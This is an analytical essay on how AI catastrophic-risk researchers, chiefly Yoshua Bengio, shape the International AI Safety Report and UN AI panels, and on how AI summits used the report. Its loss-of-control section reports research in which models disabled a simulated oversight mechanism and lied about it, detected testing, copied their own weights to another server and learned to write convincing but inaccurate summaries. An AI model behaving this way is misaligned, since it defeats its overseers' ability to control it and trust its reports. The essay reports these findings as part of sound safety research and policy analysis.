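# AI risk researchers on the International AI Safety Report and UN advisory panels

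## The panels, the researchers appointed to them, and what influence would look like

Since 2023, governments and the United Nations have set up three international expert bodies to assess artificial intelligence (AI). The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of research. The High-Level Advisory Body on AI (the UN advisory body) advised the UN Secretary-General in 2023 and 2024. The UN General Assembly appointed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN scientific panel) in February 2026. People known for warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, have held seats on all three. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN scientific panel. Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor and philanthropist, sat on the UN advisory body.

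None of these bodies can make or enforce rules. Their members can describe problems to governments, and members of one body can also propose remedies, but governments are free to ignore them. A seat may still matter a good deal if it lets its holder decide what governments discuss. Or it may mainly lend the holder's scientific standing to a document that many people had to agree on, and to the governments that asked for it.

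### Three bodies and their mandates

According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the Secretary-General convened the body for 12 months from 26 October 2023 to analyse AI and recommend ways to govern it internationally. On 1 November, the countries at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, issued a declaration on the risks of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. The next day the UK, as host, named Bengio to chair a report on the state of the science. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set out much of the design: a "narrowly defined scope", a synthesis of existing research, an Expert Advisory Panel of people from the participating countries, and no policy recommendations. The report now covers general-purpose AI, systems that can do many different tasks, such as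 large language models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second full edition.

The UN advisory body proposed the UN scientific panel in its final report. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The same resolution set up the panel's audience, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others that first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel describes the advisory body as a temporary group with a policy mandate and the panel as a standing scientific group.

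| | International AI Safety Report | UN advisory body | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | UK government, with the support of the countries at the Bletchley summit | UN Secretary-General | UN General Assembly |
| Who appoints | The UK chose the chair; over 30 countries and international organisations nominate the Expert Advisory Panel | UN Secretary-General, from over 2,000 nominations | General Assembly, from a list that the Secretary-General draws up after an open call (over 2,600 applications) |
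| How many people | A chair and a writing team of over 30; over 100 experts contribute | 39 members from 33 countries | 40 members with three-year terms, at most two of any nationality or affiliation |
| What it produces | A recurring synthesis of research on capabilities and risks | An interim report and a final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) | One summary report a year, and thematic briefs if it wishes |
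| May it recommend policy? | No | Yes, this was its task | No: "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| Source | UK government; Bengio and colleagues | United Nations | UN General Assembly; United Nations |

The General Assembly set the scope of the panel and the Dialogue before it appointed anyone. Neither may address military AI. The panel presents its report at the Dialogue, but two co-chairs appointed by the President of the General Assembly identify the main topics for discussion. The resolution lists seven themes they can draw on, including safe and trustworthy systems, the shortage of AI capacity in developing countries, human rights and open-source software.

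None of the three bodies needs government approval for what it writes, unlike the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate assessment body. Governments approve each IPCC Summary for Policymakers line by line, in consultation with the authors, and then "accept" the full report without line-by-line discussion (IPCC, 2024). They also approve the outline beforehand, and De Pryck describes in *Governmental Approval* how some of them have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" at that stage. The procedure gives governments a sense that they own the result, but it makes the result somewhat less blunt.

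The International AI Safety Report's writers have "full discretion" over its content, and the UN does not review or approve the findings of its scientific panel. Whoever leads these bodies therefore has more room to shape the text than an IPCC author, and governments have less reason to feel bound by it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) anticipated this trade-off. It advised the UN to copy the IPCC by involving member states deeply, and to leave fast, narrow assessments of advanced AI to independent scientists elsewhere. The General Assembly chose an independent panel instead.

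### Bengio, Tallinn and who counts as a catastrophic-risk researcher

Yoshua Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In 2023 he began warning publicly that people could lose control of advanced AI, and he is now co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer designs. He was already on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board when the UK picked him to lead the International AI Safety Report. On 3 March 2026 the members of the UN scientific panel elected him co-chair alongside Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

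Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer, not a scientist, who helped build Skype and has since put much of his money into research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. He has also invested in AI companies, including DeepMind and Anthropic. The UN advisory body would have had little reason to choose him for scientific prestige, though it also wanted members from business and civil society.

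A panel member counts here as a "catastrophic-risk researcher" if they signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, or if before their appointment they had published on catastrophic risk from AI or founded an organisation to study it. The one-sentence statement calls for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it. Tallinn qualifies through the institutes he founded, although this stretches the word "researcher" somewhat.

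The test includes people whom few would describe this way. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose products the panels assess. James Manyika, a Google executive and co-chair of the UN advisory body, also signed. A signature doesn't show whether a person thinks the danger is likely and near, or remote but worth some precaution.

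Counting signatories also misses some people who fear a catastrophe. They may dislike open letters or the comparison with nuclear war, and the American non-profit that collected the names will not have reached every country from which the UN recruits. The count doesn't show who prevails in the drafting either. At least three of the 24 senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report signed the statement: Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. Another adviser, Arvind Narayanan, is a Princeton computer scientist who has argued at length against basing policy on extinction forecasts.

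### Agenda power

Political scientists used to look for power in decisions. Robert Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. In his study of city politics in New Haven, Connecticut, in the 1950s, he looked at who won when the city made decisions. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that some disputes never come up for a decision. In passages quoted in SLCC's textbook chapter *The Nature of Political Power*, they argue that A also exercises power by building up values and procedures that confine public debate to questions harmless to A. An observer who counts only votes and rulings will miss this. Bachrach and Baratz advised looking first at the "rules of the game" and asking who gains from them.

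Agenda power here means the ability to decide which questions people take up, and in what terms, before anyone decides on the answers. One place to look for it is the contents page of an expert report. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. They explained that a narrower report would complement other work, including the UN scientific panel's. A critic who thinks talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms could describe this change, in Bachrach and Baratz's terms, as removing a rival set of problems from the agenda.

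The panels' rules can also work against the researchers appointed to them. Many who fear a catastrophe from AI want binding limits on its development, but two of the three bodies are not allowed to propose any. The UN scientific panel is also not allowed to cover military AI, which worries many of the same people. Governments set these exclusions before the experts joined.

Bachrach and Baratz explain how an issue stays off the agenda, and John Kingdon gives the standard account of how one gets on to it. Maricopa's *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* summarises his account as three "streams" that must coincide: a recognised problem, a worked-out policy idea and a favourable political mood. When they do, a window of opportunity opens, usually briefly, and people whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs try to use it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) divides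 these people into visible ones, such as lobbyists, and "hidden" ones, such as analysts and academics. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 seems to have opened a window for AI risk. Pouget and colleagues credit it with the urgency and momentum behind the UK's report.

Kingdon was vague about who does what in each stream. In *Who Is a Stream?*, Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) argue that "epistemic communities", groups of experts in the relevant field, define problems, while other groups design remedies and fight over their adoption. They also use the political scientist Åsa Knaggård's idea of a "problem broker", a person who tries to get policymakers to accept a particular framing of a problem without suggesting what to do about it. This is close to the role of a chair whose panel may not recommend policy. So the panel can still influence the agenda despite the ban on recommendations, but only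 through how it frames problems. Mukherjee and Howlett also caution that individuals don't control when opportunities arise, citing a review of the research on Kingdon's model that describes entrepreneurs as "surfers waiting for the big wave".

### Lending credibility

The other reading starts from why governments want experts. Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, distinguished three ways an organisation uses knowledge. The use is instrumental when research changes what the organisation does. An organisation can also use knowledge to legitimise itself, gaining authority from being seen to consult experts, more or less regardless of what they conclude. Or it can use knowledge to substantiate a position it already holds, when it wants findings to use against its opponents. Only the instrumental use gives the expert any say over policy. In the other two, the expert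 makes a document or policy more credible without changing it.

Boswell, a political scientist at Edinburgh, also expected organisations judged by their results to tend towards instrumental use, and those judged by their statements and decisions to tend towards legitimation. She expected substantiation on contested subjects where the opposing sides accept that evidence should settle the dispute. If she is right, the same report could serve to legitimise the Global Dialogue, which has no power to regulate, and to guide the work of an office that tests AI models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

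Publicity is one of Boswell's indicators. In *Research impact on policy-making is often understood in instrumentalist terms* (2014), she argued that governments advertise research when its value to them is symbolic. When research has changed a policy, they have less reason to mention it, since the political reward comes from the policy's effects. At the end of the Bletchley summit, a UK government press release announced that the "Godfather of AI" would lead the new report, which is how a government behaves when it wants to benefit from an expert's reputation. This is weak evidence, because officials who intended to act on the whole report would probably have used the nickname too.

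Her own evidence comes from immigration policy. She chose the European Commission's migration network as her 2008 case because both the organisation and the subject made symbolic use likely, and she called the study a "plausibility probe", not a test. In 2014 she wrote that policymakers in Britain, Germany and the Commission probably valued most of the research they used for its symbolic functions, but she acknowledged that this might be less common in technical fields. AI policy is more technical than immigration policy, so her categories are safer to apply to it than her estimate of how much research use is symbolic.

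Both readings can also be true of the same seat, because panel members can use their reputations to bargain. De Pryck retells a story from John Broome, a philosopher and IPCC author. When governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from a 2014 report, the authors threatened to resign, and the delegates became more cooperative. As Broome put it, "They did not really want us to go." A chair whose reputation a government has advertised has similar leverage, if he is willing to threaten to resign.

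### What the cases can test

The readings lead to different expectations on four points, and documents and dates can go some way towards settling each.

1. Who chooses the topics and the authors. If a seat carries agenda power, the chair or the members make these choices, and some of the choices surprise the sponsors. If it mainly lends credibility, officials fix the scope and then look for a name to put on it. The International AI Safety Report began with some of both: Pouget and colleagues note that the UK set the procedures on its own and granted the chair full editorial control.

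2. Whether the text differs from what a different chair would have produced. Nobody can run the process again with someone else in charge, so the comparison needs stand-ins, such as other groups' reports on the same subject, changes between editions and recorded dissents. Ireland's representative on the Expert Advisory Panel, for example, noted a concern that the tone of the 2024 interim report was "excessively negative". Page counts are a cruder measure. In the 2026 edition the section on loss of control (situations in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system) runs to about eight pages and is the longest of eight sections on risks, but four others run to about seven. And the Bletchley Declaration had already mentioned issues of control the day before the UK announced its chair, so a chair with milder views might have given the subject as much room.

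3. Whether governments take up the panel's subjects. Agenda power should leave a trail in which a subject appears in a panel's report and only later in summit declarations, laws or official work programmes, preferably in the panel's own terms. On the credibility reading, governments welcome the report and go on with the agenda they had.

4. Whether governments cite the report for decisions they have already made. Here the order of events matters most. A citation attached to a settled policy points to substantiation. One that appears while officials are still choosing between options is better evidence of influence, though they may have been leaning that way already.

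These tests will tend to understate slow influence. Boswell's argument about publicity means that a missing citation proves little. She also refers to Carol Weiss's older idea of "enlightenment", in which concepts from research gradually enter government thinking until officials no longer know where they got them. Steven Lukes, whom SLCC discusses alongside Bachrach and Baratz, went further and argued that the most effective power shapes what people want. If researchers had persuaded ministers that thoroughly, a historian would find no disagreement between them.

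### When influence comes before the seat

Even when policy follows the report, the order can mislead, because the appointment may itself be a result of influence. The Statement on AI Risk had put extinction in the headlines five months before Bletchley. Bengio was then one of eight outside reviewers of *Frontier AI*, the discussion paper that UK officials prepared for the summit. By the time the UK named him chair, it had convened a summit on frontier risks, secured a declaration about them and written the scope of the report. British interest in catastrophic risk came before his appointment and helps to explain it. Later attention to the subject may also have the same causes as the appointment, such as ChatGPT and the open letters.

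Officials had other people available, since the reviewers included Narayanan and Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping advanced AI under human control. From a field with a range of views, the UK chose Bengio as chair, a Turing Award winner whose stated worry matched the theme of its summit. That choice is consistent with two explanations. Perhaps the warnings of 2023 had worked, in which case Bengio and others had influence, but as public advocates, before they were appointed to any panel. Or ministers had settled on a policy and wanted a distinguished scientist to support it.

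His election at the UN is harder to attribute to one sponsor's preference, since 40 members from every region elected their own co-chairs. But they voted a month after the second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out, and his standing as its chair may well have helped him. Showing that a seat has influence of its own would require finding something the sponsors had not asked for when they filled it, such as a topic the chair added over their objections or a plan officials dropped after reading a draft.

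## Yoshua Bengio as chair of the International AI Safety Report

### The commission and the chair's powers

The UK chose Bengio on its own. The UK government wrote in its statement of 2 November 2023 that the countries at Bletchley Park supported the report but that the UK, as host, had commissioned its chair. It gave no reason for the choice beyond his credentials. Bengio later described the job as part of "an international mandate" from 30 countries, the EU and the UN in a post on his website, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. That is a fair description of the report, but there is no record that the other countries helped choose its chair.

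Besides setting a narrow scope and banning recommendations, the statement specified that Bengio would suggest where more research was needed and finish before the next AI summit, and that British officials would run the secretariat. If these had been the only terms, they would fit the credibility reading well.

Three months later, on 1 February 2024, the UK government set out his powers in published rules for the report, which a government press release described as inspired by bodies such as the IPCC. The government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the chair "final decision-making authority" over the scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, including the final wording. His powers, which have no equivalent among IPCC authors, also include appointing the senior advisers and chairing the meetings of the Expert Advisory Panel.

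The same rules limit how he can use these powers. Contributors have to represent a breadth of views. The text has to show where experts agree, present their disagreements objectively and stay neutral on policy. A chair who believes that AI could cause human extinction can therefore give the subject a section, choose who drafts it and settle its wording, but the section must also explain why other experts disagree.

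The writers' "full discretion" over the content means they are independent of governments, but Bengio has the last word within the team. In his foreword to the May 2024 interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that it had been important to him that the UK agreed to the writers' "complete independence". He may have used his reputation to make this a condition of taking the job, but he doesn't describe any negotiation.

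The ban on policy recommendations is less strict than it sounds. The interim report claimed in its conclusion that "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need" to build consensus and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. This is effectively a recommendation, though a very general one. The full editions set out "challenges for policymakers", which are decisions that somebody will have to make. In the 2026 passage on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues included the question of whether there should be rules on the access and permissions that AI systems get, but took no position on it. Raising the question still gives the report a mild form of agenda-setting power, because it reaches officials who had never thought about permissions for AI agents.

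The ban does seem to have kept some of Bengio's own urgency out of the report. The interim report's executive summary ends with the thought that the decisions of societies and governments will determine the future of AI. When Bengio summarised the report on his website, he turned this thought into advice that people should use their collective agency "as soon as possible", since nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive. The difference is small, but this is about the closest comparison available of the same material with and without the constraint of a consensus document.

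### How an edition takes shape

Work on an edition starts with setting its scope. Bengio credited the Expert Advisory Panel with helping to shape the scope of the interim report before the panel commented on the full draft. Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025, and Bengio wrote that the decision to cover only "emerging risks" followed "extensive consultation".

He then appoints the writers. The secretariat advises him on the choice and handles recruitment. As Bengio and colleagues describe the process for 2026, specialists outside the team read early drafts of the sections. A combined draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and invited companies and civil society groups. The writers and the chair consider the comments and adopt those they think appropriate.

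Bengio kept companies from reviewing the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan had nominated a Sony executive, Hiroaki Kitano, to the Expert Advisory Panel. He let them review the first full edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft did so. OpenAI joined them for the second.

Under the 2024 rules, the panel meets at least twice for each report. Bengio and the secretariat try to bring its members to agreement, and if they fail, he decides. Members then see a near-final version. They cannot veto any of it, but anyone who still disagrees can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

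In the July 2025 membership list of the panel for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, about half the members worked for governments or international organisations, and the rest were mostly academics and heads of research institutes. The American member was a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. The Chinese member was Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had signed the Statement on AI Risk.

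By November 2025 the front matter included a notice that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy or regulatory approach. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) includes the notice, as does the 2026 edition. It makes it easier for governments with very different policies to stay involved, because a nominee can correct a passage on cyberattacks without committing their country to anything. It also means that nobody can hold a government to the findings on the grounds that its nominee read them. The 2026 edition goes a little further in the same direction by listing the countries and organisations that made nominations but naming the nominees only on a website.

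British officials have sometimes overstated the panel's role. On the web page for the UK government's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, they said the panel had overseen the work, but the rules give that job to the chair.

After the writers, the secretariat probably works most closely with the text. It sits mainly in the UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025. The secretariat collects the panel's comments, coordinates the edits and advises Bengio on making the report suitable for a policy audience. Bengio's institute, Mila, supplied two of the secretariat's ten members for the January 2025 report and five of the 14 in February 2026.

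This arrangement puts the report close to one of its likely users. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* lists the interim report among the institute's own outputs, under the heading "Product 3". The 2026 section on loss of control also uses the institute's research as evidence, including a chart of its tests of how well two models performed the steps they would need to copy themselves onto new computers.

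None of this shows that an official changed a finding. On its page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK government said there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This assurance comes from the report's sponsor, and it is too strong. Government nominees and AI companies comment on drafts, so it would be more accurate to say that they had no control over the content.

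### Who writes and who advises

Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, was lead writer of both the interim report and the January 2025 edition. Sören Mindermann, a machine learning researcher at Mila, was the scientific lead. The lead writers of the 2026 edition were Stephen Clare, who lists his affiliation as "independent", and Carina Prunkl, a philosopher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Privitera and Mindermann advised Bengio during the planning phase and stayed on as consultants.

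Of these four, Mindermann is most clearly a catastrophic-risk researcher. In October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, he, Bengio, Hinton and others warned in a paper on managing the risks of rapid AI progress that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems. Privitera, Clare and Prunkl are harder to classify. Prunkl is better known for work on AI and human autonomy, a subject that became a section of the report in the edition she led.

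Several of the other writers qualify as AI risk researchers through their publications. Mantas Mazeika, who helped write the first two texts, had co-authored an overview of catastrophic AI risks in 2023. David Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who joined for 2026, had argued in early 2025 that humanity could lose its influence gradually, without a sudden takeover by machines. Tom Davidson, who also joined for 2026, had studied how quickly AI might outgrow human oversight.

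People who doubt such scenarios are also well represented. Narayanan has been a senior adviser since the interim report. His collaborator Sayash Kapoor joined the writing group for the January 2025 edition and stayed for 2026. Between those editions, the two published a long essay that treats AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread. The economist Daron Acemoglu, a senior adviser to both full editions, argued in 2024 that the safety debate gives too much attention to machines that develop malign goals of their own. Deborah Raji, who wrote for the first two texts, had argued in an article published shortly before Bletchley that AI's present harms matter more than its imagined future ones.

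Bengio recruited people who do not share his worry, including Raji and Kapoor, and he probably would not have done so if he had wanted only to amplify it. The rules required some breadth but did not name anyone. Involving such people was also likely to make the report more persuasive to governments.

Of the 28 people in the writing group for the first full edition in January 2025, 13 returned for the second in February 2026. Those who left included Raji; Emma Strubell, known for measuring AI's energy use; Shayne Longpre, who studies the rights attached to training data; and Chinasa Okolo, who works on AI in developing countries. The second edition also dropped most of their subjects. The newcomers included two people from Forethought, a research group concerned with the long-term consequences of advanced AI, and one from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The team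 looks more like it changed to fit the report's scope than to purge sceptics, since Mazeika also left and Kapoor stayed. Still, anyone in the group who wanted more on bias or energy use had fewer allies in 2026.

### Loss of control from one edition to the next

Loss of control is a good place to look for signs that the choice of chair affected the text, because it is Bengio's best-known worry and experts disagree about it more than about fraud or privacy. The table compares the three main texts, and its January 2025 column draws on Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*.

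| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second full edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | One of 13 risks, under "malfunctions" | One of 13 risks, under "malfunctions" | One of 8 risks, under "malfunctions" |
| Length | A little over 3 pages | 10 pages | 8 pages |
| Share of the pages before the conclusion | About 4% | About 5% | About 5.5% |
| How the writers describe expert opinion | Some find it implausible, others likely, and some a low-likelihood risk worth considering for its severity | Some find it implausible, others likely, and some a "modest-likelihood" risk that warrants attention for its severity | Some find it implausible, while others think it likely enough to merit attention, given its severity |
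| What they find about current systems | No significant risk | No meaningful risk, but rudimentary versions of some relevant capabilities | Early signs of relevant capabilities, below the level needed |
| Source | Bengio | Bengio | Bengio and colleagues |

The interim report is the most cautious of the three. It defines loss of control as a future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own), even once they are clearly causing harm. It calls the plausibility of this "highly contentious" and notes that losing control of some systems need not be a catastrophe, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The section on loss of control mentions extinction only in a quotation from the Statement on AI Risk, and adds that the statement does not explicitly mention loss of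 control.

Much of their evidence was mathematical. In some models, an idealised agent resists interference because interference could stop it from reaching its goal. The agent may also gather resources and avoid deactivation, whatever its goal is. The report noted that these results might not carry over to real systems, because most of the proofs assume that training gives the agent a random goal, whereas developers can influence which goals a model acquires. It also noted that scientists' opinions cannot replace research. That caveat applies to Bengio, the report's own chair, who had signed the statement it quotes.

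In January 2025 the section grew to ten pages, and extinction moved into its opening summary. According to the summary, some experts "give credence to outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of ...". The October 2023 paper by Bengio, Mindermann and others had similarly paired marginalisation with extinction. This is one of the few places where the wording can plausibly be traced to the chair and his scientific lead, although the sentence only reports what some experts believe.

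The longer section has a clearer argument. It distinguishes "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that oversight lapses, from "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine oversight. It focuses on the active kind, which requires that a system have certain capabilities and use them against its overseers. A forecast that AI will become more capable therefore does not by itself justify the worry. The section lists ten relevant capabilities, including deception, persuasion, offensive hacking and the ability to improve AI.

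A system might use such capabilities because somebody told it to, or because its training went wrong in one of two ways. First, developers might reward the wrong thing. In one study, an AI system received feedback on its summaries from people who had too little time to check them, and it learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate. Second, the system might learn the wrong behavior from correct feedback. Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game, but during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program still went to the old location.

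The International AI Safety Report found mixed evidence on whether better AI would make these problems easier or harder to fix. It was more definite about timing, concluding that nobody can rule out systems acquiring the necessary capabilities within several years if progress is extremely rapid, but that they probably won't if progress is slower.

Bengio also added a first-person "Chair's note" to this edition. Writing had ended on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. The note discusses those results, and markers throughout the key findings refer readers to it. Bengio wrote that the trends behind the results "could have profound implications for AI risks" and included loss of control among the risks concerned. He also acknowledged that there was no evidence yet about the model's effects in the real world. Any chair might have added an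 update, since the results bore on much of the report, but Bengio put his own interpretation of them ahead of the executive summary, without the collective drafting that the rest of the report had gone through.

Between the two full editions, the team began issuing shorter "key updates" because a yearly report could not keep up with the field. The first, in October 2025, covered new evidence on capabilities and risks. These included biological and cyber risks and the difficulty of overseeing increasingly advanced models, according to the summary in the second update. The second, in November, dealt with safeguards. It mentioned research on keeping "human control over increasingly autonomous systems", but none of its six headline findings is about loss of control, Bengio's main worry. They concern layered defences, attacks on safeguards, freely downloadable models, poisoned training data, ways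 to trace AI-generated content, and the safety frameworks that companies publish.

The February 2026 section is shorter again, but it has much more experimental evidence. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Leading models had started to detect when they were being tested, which makes tests a less reliable guide to how they behave in use. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what appeared to be its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to a new server when it had the chance.

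The report also described failures. Models still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably get past the identity checks needed to rent computing power. A loss of control would need many such abilities working together over long periods. The report also added a third condition to the two from 2025, that people must deploy the system where it can do damage, with access to important infrastructure and permission to act on it.

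The reports' account of expert opinion on loss of control changed in a less obvious direction. They described the risk as "low-likelihood" in 2024 and "modest-likelihood" in 2025, which suggests slightly more concern. The 2026 summary no longer mentions the experts who consider loss of control likely as a separate group, although the body of the section still refers to people who find even human extinction plausible. None of the three texts explains these changes or counts how many experts hold each view.

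Much of the growth in pages on loss of control reflects the expansion of the whole report, which more than doubled in length between the interim and first full editions, rather than Bengio's influence. Loss of control is the longest risk section in 2026, but in 2025 the section on the environment was longer, at 11 pages, and it was removed when the report's scope narrowed. New experiments account for much of the remaining growth. Another chair would have had the same studies to summarise, although one who thought loss of control far-fetched might have given them less space or put them under reliability.

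Bengio's interests show more clearly in the 2026 report's passage on remedies. Among several research directions, the report describes attempts to build AI systems that make predictions without pursuing goals, which could then act as a check on less trustworthy AI agents. This closely matches the programme of LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio helps to lead. The 2024 rules require openness about contributors' interests, and the title page gives his LawZero affiliation. The work gets only a short mention in a long list, but a different chair's team might not have included it.

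### Recorded dissent and the argument over scope

The interim report ends with an appendix headed "Differing views". It has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, Ireland's nominee to the panel. None of the other 31 members recorded an objection.

His complaint about an "excessively negative" tone was partly practical. He accepted that the report described the future of AI as open, but feared its language would give policymakers the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which would weaken its effect on them. In the second entry he asked for more on how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people receive, and on the regulatory approaches that might help. He also called the absence of human rights assessments from the report a "significant omission".

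Seoighe, the only recorded dissenter, found the report both too alarming and too narrow. These objections are consistent, because a report with little on rights or regulation gives a worried minister less to work with. Before publication, he had praised the project in the Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety* as a way to avoid regulating in a hurry later.

In his note to the interim report, printed just before the appendix, Bengio addressed many of the same points without mentioning Seoighe. He conceded that lack of time had left "many important issues unaddressed or only covered briefly". He promised more coverage of the environment and of the gap between countries that develop AI and those that don't. He defended the restriction to general-purpose AI as "the right decision", and wrote that a balanced discussion had been especially important to him.

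The next edition partly addressed both complaints. One of its key findings begins "AI does not happen to us", and the report adds that uncertainty about the technology "can evoke fatalism". This reads like a reply to Seoighe's point about tone, although no document connects them. On the second complaint, he said in Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025) that Irish experts had objected to the treatment of human rights in earlier drafts and that "the team in the UK" had dealt with it in later ones. Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, also joined as a senior adviser. The ban on recommendations made Seoighe's request for regulatory options harder to grant.

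A single nominee could therefore get changes made by objecting. That counts against the idea that the chair simply imposes his view, but one would also expect it of a consensus document whose sponsor wants every country to keep taking part. Neither full edition lists a "Differing views" section in its contents. The members may have been satisfied, or may have seen little point in a printed objection. The January 2025 edition does acknowledge that its contributors disagreed on several questions, "minor and major".

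At least one reader among those most worried about AI also seems to have been content. Their post on LessWrong, a forum popular with such people, has the same title as the report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The writer called the interim edition a "pretty good summary" and about as near to expert consensus as anyone was likely to get. The writer praised the report for its standing and balance, which would matter to someone hoping to show it to a sceptic.

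The dispute over breadth resumed in 2026, when Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report's scope. They wanted to complement the UN scientific panel, and they argued that policymakers most need help where scientific understanding is most limited, because it is hardest there to know whether to act. This is a reasonable way to use a limited number of pages, but it doesn't fully answer Seoighe's earlier objection, since governments may ignore evidence on discrimination or energy use even when it is plentiful. The UN panel, which was supposed to cover the wider questions, had only just been appointed and had published nothing.

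The 2026 edition's narrower scope also brought the report closer to the UK's original commission, which had asked for a narrow report on frontier AI. The interim report and the first full edition kept to the most capable systems but covered a very wide range of harms, including those related to copyright. The 2026 edition cites the Bletchley Declaration in support of its focus. If Bengio's control of the scope is a form of agenda power, he first used it, with the panel's encouragement, to go well beyond the risks he is known for, and he returned to them only once another body existed to cover the rest. The sponsors could hardly have been surprised by the narrowing, and a campaigner with a free hand would not have broadened the scope first.

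### The series in late 2026

The latest edition, from February 2026, is based on evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Agents now often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the edition's finding that long autonomous operation was "not yet feasible" needs to be reassessed. The key updates were meant to address this problem, but even they take time to write and review.

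The series also has no permanent secretariat. In January 2025 the UK government committed to providing one until a suitable international body could take over, and expected discussions at the UN and among the national AI safety institutes to inform the choice. It confirmed Bengio as chair for 2025 only. A year later he was still chair, the AI Security Institute still ran most of the secretariat, and the British Crown still owned the copyright. The United States, which had a nominee in July 2025, was no longer on the list of nominating countries.

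As a result, the formal basis for his authority is slightly odd. The February 2024 rules that give him the final say cover only the interim report and the January 2025 edition, and they call for a review before any further reports. The UK government's web page for the rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), records one update since then, to the list of panel members. The 2026 edition describes a similar process and gives the chair "ultimate responsibility" for the text, so in practice Bengio's position seems unchanged. But a government that wanted to replace him or reduce the chair's power would not have to break any published rule to do so.

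## How the Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits used the report

The UK wanted the International AI Safety Report to inform governments, and its publication schedule follows that of their AI summits. Bengio published the interim report just before the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition less than two weeks before the Paris summit in February 2025, and the second about two weeks before the New Delhi summit in February 2026. If chairing the report gives him influence over governments' agendas, its subjects should appear in what they signed at these summits.

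Some of those subjects were on the agenda before the report existed. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU said the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". None of the later summit declarations uses the word "catastrophic".

The Seoul summit produced a leaders' declaration, an annex on safety science and a longer ministerial statement. All three appear in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Paris and New Delhi each produced one main text. CSIS, an American think tank, summarises the Paris text in *France's AI Action Summit*, and the Embassy of India, Belgrade, gives the full New Delhi text in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

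| | Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | New Delhi, 18–19 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition available | Interim report | First full edition | Second full edition |
| Does the text name the report? | Yes, in the leaders' annex and the ministers' statement | No | No |
| Does it mention severe or catastrophic risks? | "Severe" risks, including chemical and biological weapons and evasion of human oversight | No | No, and the words "risk" and "safety" are absent |
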